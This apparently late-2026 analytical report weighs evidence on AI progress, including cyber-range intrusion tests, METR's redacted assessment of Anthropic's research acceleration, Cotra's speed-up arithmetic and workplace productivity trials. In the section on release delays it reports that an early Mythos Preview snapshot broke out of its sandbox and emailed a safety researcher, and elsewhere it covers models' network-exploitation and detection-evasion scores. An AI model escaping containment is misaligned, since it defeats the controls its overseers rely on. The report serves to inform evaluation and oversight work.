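Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. Both newer models passed every completed run, so they differ only in time and cost. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

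The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. Zorz adds that the network was small and lacked the cloud services that most real organisations use.

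These conditions make the test a poor guide to how often Astra could break into a real company. They matter much less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same network and failed. But the change from no successes to a perfect record may overstate the improvement. The task was long and the test gave no credit for partial progress, so a moderate gain in reliability at each step could have been enough to produce that change.

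*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, shows more clearly which skills improved. The model scored 100% on tasks involving finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection was 52%, compared with the older model's 51%. Nobody was watching for intruders on the network in AISI's test, so that test largely left out evasion. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

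### Disputed credit for a discovery in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system adapted for gene editing. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the discovery's novelty because he considered it essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

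Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The company told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If so, Claude could have reached a real result independently, though not first. But a good hint about where to look might have contributed much to the discovery, and the finished result would look the same with or without one.

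Mathematics has this problem too, because Lean can show that a proof is correct but not who had the ideas. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. Human guidance would matter a great deal in judging how well the models work alone, but less in judging whether people and AI together can do more than before.

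As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did. Finding out takes laboratory work, which is slower and more expensive than checking a proof. The many new proofs are therefore strong evidence against a plateau in mathematical reasoning, but weak evidence about fields where success is harder to recognise.

### Solving, understanding and laboratory work

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems but argue that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always taught mathematicians something that helped with others. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, far more than mathematicians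 could absorb in the weeks before the next results arrived.

This is an objection to treating solved problems as a measure of progress in mathematics, not evidence against the models' ability, since a correct proof is just as hard to find if nobody reads it. But it does mean that the benefits may come much later. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but based on the exponent he gives, it would save less than a trillionth of the work on a billion data points. He does expect some of the ideas behind the results to have practical value once mathematicians understand them.

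*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) also found little evidence of practical help. In this randomised trial, 153 beginners worked in a real biology laboratory, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, but the difference was not significant. So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

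The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it does not measure how much Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would help a beginner today. AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad that same summer, yet the models in the trial gave novices no measurable help in finishing a set of laboratory tasks.

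## Unreleased models and AI-assisted research inside the companies

An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics before anyone outside the company could use it. Released models show the frontier as it was weeks or months earlier, and sometimes only a restricted version of it.

### How far public models lag

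The delay varies a great deal from one model to the next:

| Model | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use in the first quarter of 2026 | April 2026, for selected organisations only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had solved the ten problems by about 1 August 2026 | September 2026 |

The general public got its first model of Mythos Preview's class, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so testing it on those requests would have measured the weaker model. In an article republished by Fred Talks (2026), the journalist Kai Williams describes one incident behind Anthropic's caution in April. An early snapshot of Mythos Preview emailed the safety researcher Sam Bowman to say that it had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain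 it.

Release delays distort the measured pace of progress only when their length changes. If every model came out three months late, a chart of public scores would shift three months to the right but keep the same slope. If a company's delay grew from one month to four over a year, however, the public would see nine months' worth of progress in that year and might report a 25% slowdown. If the company then cleared its backlog, its progress would seem to accelerate.

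Companies can also run their models with far more computing power than customers use. The forecaster Peter Wildeford puts the difference at "like 10,000x", which is more a figure of speech than a measurement. But a company that can make thousands of attempts at a problem will get results that its customers cannot reproduce with the same model.

Much of the data also stays inside the companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company's August report with disclosing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it could have withheld.

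### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a company's internal progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how it was done. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

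The data covered both released and unreleased models. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that changing delays before public release would not distort the results. METR did not run the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

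METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal benchmark index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

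The result depends partly on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's 1.9 with Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7, which excluded the newest internal models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He says that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The later internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's public index also support a figure of about 1.7.

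METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, it suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case adding the competitors' models distorts the comparison. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and what follows depends heavily on the answer.

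METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Summaries of the finding often omit the limit to well-specified tasks. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR is also uncertain how these benchmark scores relate to broader real-world ability, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

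### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic took up large-scale reinforcement learning late and was catching up. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the remaining acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

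The 80% applies only to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI is responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. If the true figure is 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3. That would not be very surprising, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

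For now, AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

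Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

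The redactions affect readers' confidence in some claims more than others. Public scores provide a fair check on the claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster, so readers need to take only part of it on trust. They have no such check on the 80% figure, and METR's reasons for it are redacted, so they have only the opinion of a few well-informed people who are themselves unsure. The same is true of the finding that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration.

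METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic used redactions to shape the findings. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer; a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

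### The threshold of a doubled pace

The figure of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy, revised in July 2026, sets an early-warning threshold there. The company meets the threshold when its overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and when AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's statements moved towards the threshold during the year:

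| Date in 2026 | Where | Effect of AI on Anthropic's pace |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | Well short of a sustained doubling |
| August | Public version of the risk report | Significantly faster, but not yet doubled |
| August | Private version of the risk report | Central estimate just under 2, with a doubling plausible |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
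| By early November | Filing for its stock-market listing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |

METR read both versions of Anthropic's August report. It calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating of this catastrophic risk at "low" with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

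Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. However, METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and it warns that Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The policy asks for a comparison with the fastest sustained pace, which could give a ratio below two from the same data.

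### From a doubled pace to researchers working ten times as fast

Cotra's larger argument is that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. The argument has three steps, and each adds an assumption.

In the first, Cotra treats training compute as a separate input. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the company's methods use that power, and researchers improve only the methods. Suppose each input used to provide half of the yearly progress. If compute still provides the same amount, doubling the total requires methods to provide 1.5 times the old total instead of half of it, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to provide two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty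 about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

The second step concerns experiments. Researchers find better methods by having ideas and testing them, and tests need computing power too. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI increases research labour but not the compute available for experiments, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

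The third assumption is that ideas get harder to find. After a year at double the old pace, researchers face problems as hard as those they would otherwise have reached in two years, but the company has had only one year to hire more people. AI has to make up for this shortfall in staff, which grows each month, just to keep the pace from falling. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

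A tenfold speed-up in this sense means much more than giving each researcher nine assistants. Cotra compares it to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, so thinking, reading and meetings speed up as well as coding.

Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. These are the results of the first two steps for different starting figures, if methods used to provide half of all progress:

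| Pace due to AI | Needed improvement in methods | Labour speed-up, equal weights | Labour speed-up, labour weighted 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (Cotra's starting point) | 3.0 times | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 1.7 (METR's 1.9, 80% from AI) | 2.4 times | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 1.3 (METR's 1.4, 80% from AI) | 1.6 times | 2.7 | 2.5 |

With the all-developer estimate, the required speed-up for researchers is less than threefold. The last column uses a weighting proposed by Greenblatt, which affects the result less than the choice of starting figure does. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applies that weighting to research progress as a whole, without first setting training compute aside. On that basis, doubling the pace requires a speed-up of only about 3.5 times.

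The calculation also treats AECI points as equal steps in capability, but the test results don't establish that the steps are equal for AECI or for Epoch's index.

Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, because faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. A simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But the argument's second step implies that, with experiment compute fixed, doubling the rate of discovery again would require raising the labour speed-up from tenfold to fortyfold, and further still as ideas get harder to find. Growth in computing power would ease this constraint. Kwa estimates that growth at about threefold a year, which on Greenblatt's weights raises total research input by a factor of 1.6 even with no further help from AI. The model therefore allows for continued acceleration, but its pace depends on the bottlenecks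 whose details Anthropic redacted.

### What staff surveys can show

Cotra points out that the estimate of 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in October, when they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The 12-fold figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. METR treats it as very loose evidence.

Earlier surveys at Anthropic produced a median productivity multiplier of 2 in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4 in March 2026, with Mythos Preview. Outsiders doubted both figures. LessWrong user wunan reports that a METR researcher suspected the first was inflated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the second, taken literally, would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having every employee work four times as fast. It considers a gain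 of that size very unlikely.

People's estimates of how much faster AI makes them can overstate how much it adds to the value of their work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked participants about both. The median answer was that AI tools made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two can easily differ, because AI may speed up only part of a job. If AI makes coding ten times as fast but coding is half of someone's job, the same work takes 55% as long, a speed-up of 1.8. People also misjudge their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

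The way a company runs and reports a survey can also introduce errors. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that its AI could not yet automate research, so such weaknesses do not all push towards exaggerating what AI can do.

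Repeating the same survey could still show whether the benefit from AI is rising or falling, even if the estimates themselves are wrong. METR's participants put the value gained from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. But they gave both answers in 2026, and their enthusiasm about that year may have affected how they remembered 2025.

### What code counts can show

Code output is easier to measure than research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in the years before AI agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

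Kwa estimated the speed-up that the figure implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a simple economic model gives a speed-up equal to the square root of the increase in code, or 2.8. This result barely changes if other work can replace coding more or less easily than the model assumes. The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they used AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams every dependency in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

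The count has since become a much less believable guide to research. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, an Infobae report from October 2026, gives the third-quarter figure from the company's securities filing as over 45 times the 2024 level. By the same square-root rule, that would mean a speed-up of 6.7, up from 2.8 a quarter earlier. The baselines differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the jump. Kwa had foreseen a reason to discount the jump. When AI writes code faster than people can read it, the code can grow longer without doing more.

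### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since many of the projects it leads may be minor ones that people would otherwise have skipped.

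Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The projection is very uncertain because it rests on only six months of data. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which new technologies often follow, reaches it as early as October 2026.

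Other internal tests are closer to ordinary benchmarks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much models can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Anthropic published these unaudited figures days after filing to go public, when it had a strong reason to show rapid progress.

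The test closest to research judgement showed a smaller gain. Anthropic compared the next step Claude proposed at difficult points in real projects with the step a human researcher took. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Researchers were more likely to choose wrongly at these difficult points, so Claude might compare less well on typical decisions.

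In a joint statement reprinted in Import AI, chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They add that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

### What outsiders can now check

Until 2026, most outside evaluators could do little more than test a finished model shortly before its release. Some can now see how a company's unreleased models score and when its staff started using them. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, including METR. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information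 and ask them to delay publication.

This access can reveal whether a company is concealing a large internal lead or misstating its pace of progress. So far it has produced only one estimate of acceleration, covering one company. For 2026, METR's website lists two pieces of work at OpenAI, a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a three-week test of the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. Other researchers still cannot repeat METR's analysis of Anthropic with the full data. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the data.

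## Benchmark gains compared with measured gains at work

Anthropic's employees said in October 2026 that AI made them about 12 times faster, but nobody had timed them. Researchers elsewhere have timed programmers, counted the software they finish, and asked reviewers whether they would accept a model's work. These researchers found much smaller gains than benchmark scores might suggest, though most of the gains have grown since early 2025.

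### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the Cursor code editor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

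Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without any more work getting done. METR's programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, and METR compared how long the tasks took:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
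| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. They could ignore the AI whenever they didn't expect it to help, so they presumably lost time partly because they couldn't tell when it was slowing them down.

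These projects were a hard test for AI because they averaged 1.1 million lines of code, had strict standards, and were already familiar to the programmers. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible causes of the slowdown they examined, and they warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured remains more relevant than the 19% figure, because it casts doubt on every later survey.

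### The follow-up trial and the survey

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. With AI, the original programmers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI helped, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to risk being assigned to work without AI.

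Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut six of them to 57 minutes and the other four to 15 minutes. AI would save a third of the total time. But if the programmer submits only the first six tasks, the trial records a saving of 5%.

Programmers who used AI agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran.

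METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. The ten returning programmers had been slower with AI in the first trial and were faster with it in the second, which also suggests that the tools had improved. But ten people is a small sample, and the confidence intervals from the two trials overlap.

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's own estimates of their gains, and such estimates were wrong in the first trial. The 349 technical workers in METR's 2026 survey expected their value gain from AI to rise from 2x in March 2026 to 2.5x a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR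 emailed took the survey, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

Outside benchmarks, code usually has to pass automatic tests and also satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the project or ask for changes. METR first compared these two standards in August 2025, using 18 fairly large tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff judged none of it ready to merge.

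METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and did not know which solutions were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the bug, some broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

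Models can also improve without the acceptance rate rising much. Claude Opus 4's rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were working solutions that maintainers rejected only for poor code quality, which may take just a few minutes to fix.

It's less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so this narrower comparison provides no evidence that the gap is growing.

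The study also puts the models at some disadvantage. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their code after a review. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. It found only one exception among 27 problems, but OpenAI's review of harder SWE-bench problems found many tests that reject correct code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could be quite different.

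### More code, less review

By 2026 there was good evidence that AI was increasing how much code people produced at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

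To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. This gave a cautious estimate of 1.46 times the earlier output. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The method cannot separate the effect of better models from anything else that affected the whole company, so AI's contribution was between 1.5 and 2.1 times.

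The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number of pull requests. This suggests that developers were not just submitting smaller pull requests to meet a target. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise either, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people undo a change only if they notice a problem with it, and the company's staff were checking changes less closely. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By the end, humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

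The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending. Its bill for Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues consider their estimate closer to an upper limit than an industry average.

Using AI also raised output more in newer code repositories. Output rose by 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This may help explain the result of METR's first trial, in which all the programmers worked on large, mature projects.

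In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code became finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

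| Measure of output | Output with all three kinds of tool (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a usable product, and may shrink further after that. The researchers also looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, Google's store for browser extensions, and the software site SourceForge. More new apps were appearing in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

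Still, later tools increased software releases more than earlier ones did. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, while agents working alongside the programmer raised them by 20%. These figures come mainly from public code, so they could miss gains in the software that companies write for their own use. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have started using them at the beginning of a busy period.

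### How one slow step limits the total

Simple arithmetic explains much of the shrinkage. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two hours to review, and AI speeds up only the writing:

| Speed of writing | Writing (hours) | Review (hours) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.6 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Instant | 0 | 2 | 4 |
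| Instant, but the code takes longer to review | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |

However good the model gets at writing code, the work can go at most four times as fast. If AI-written code takes three hours to review because it is longer or less familiar, the limit falls to 2.7 times. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

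The limit can be tighter for a team whose reviewers are already busy. With 1.5 times as many reviewers working at the old pace, the company could have handled only 1.5 times as many pull requests. It handled 3.1 times as many by reviewing less thoroughly and handing much of the work to AI.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how far extra code can make up for limited human effort. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if extra code is useless without a matching increase in human work, and higher if one can replace the other more easily. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. If code and human work have equal weight (a simplification), the formula for one stage of production is:

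output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of human work stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Once the amount of code has doubled, even a far better code-writing model can therefore add only about 5 more percentage points unless something else speeds up too.

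Output could therefore level off while models kept improving. A model no better at writing code than its predecessor could also raise output a lot if people trusted it to review code. Most of the shift to AI review at He and colleagues' company happened in less than a year, so an elasticity estimated from past data may not hold for long.

### Two tests of paid work outside programming

Two benchmarks published in autumn 2025 gave very different impressions of how well AI could do other kinds of paid work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Most tasks involve producing something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's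 without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) found that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this benchmark from 240 real projects, including animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators pass the AI's work only if it is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

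Scores have since risen quickly, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*:

| Model or agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Manus (best agent at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The jump from 2.5% to 15.8% is a rise from about 6 projects to 38, which is too large to be chance, but part of it came from a better harness. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the last three models in the table had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. The budget per project also rose from $30 at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much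 the same setup, so the model also made a large difference. Scale Labs lists no score for GPT-6 Astra or for any version of Fable after the first.

Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks. Models are good at producing text and tables, which make up much of GDPval. Many of the freelance projects require a model to operate design software and judge the result by eye. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen.

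Project length is a less likely explanation. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer, so the time-horizon method does not fit this benchmark. Models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

The two benchmarks give more similar estimates of the pace of progress than of its level. On the logistic curve used for the ECI, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the freelance benchmark corresponds to about 2.0 units of ability, and the rise from 47.6% to 83.0% on GDPval to about 1.7. Each rise took less than a year. This comparison is rough because it assumes that both benchmarks have the same slope and ignores the better harness used on one of them. But someone following only the freelance scores would have seen them stay near zero for months while the models were improving about as fast as on GDPval.

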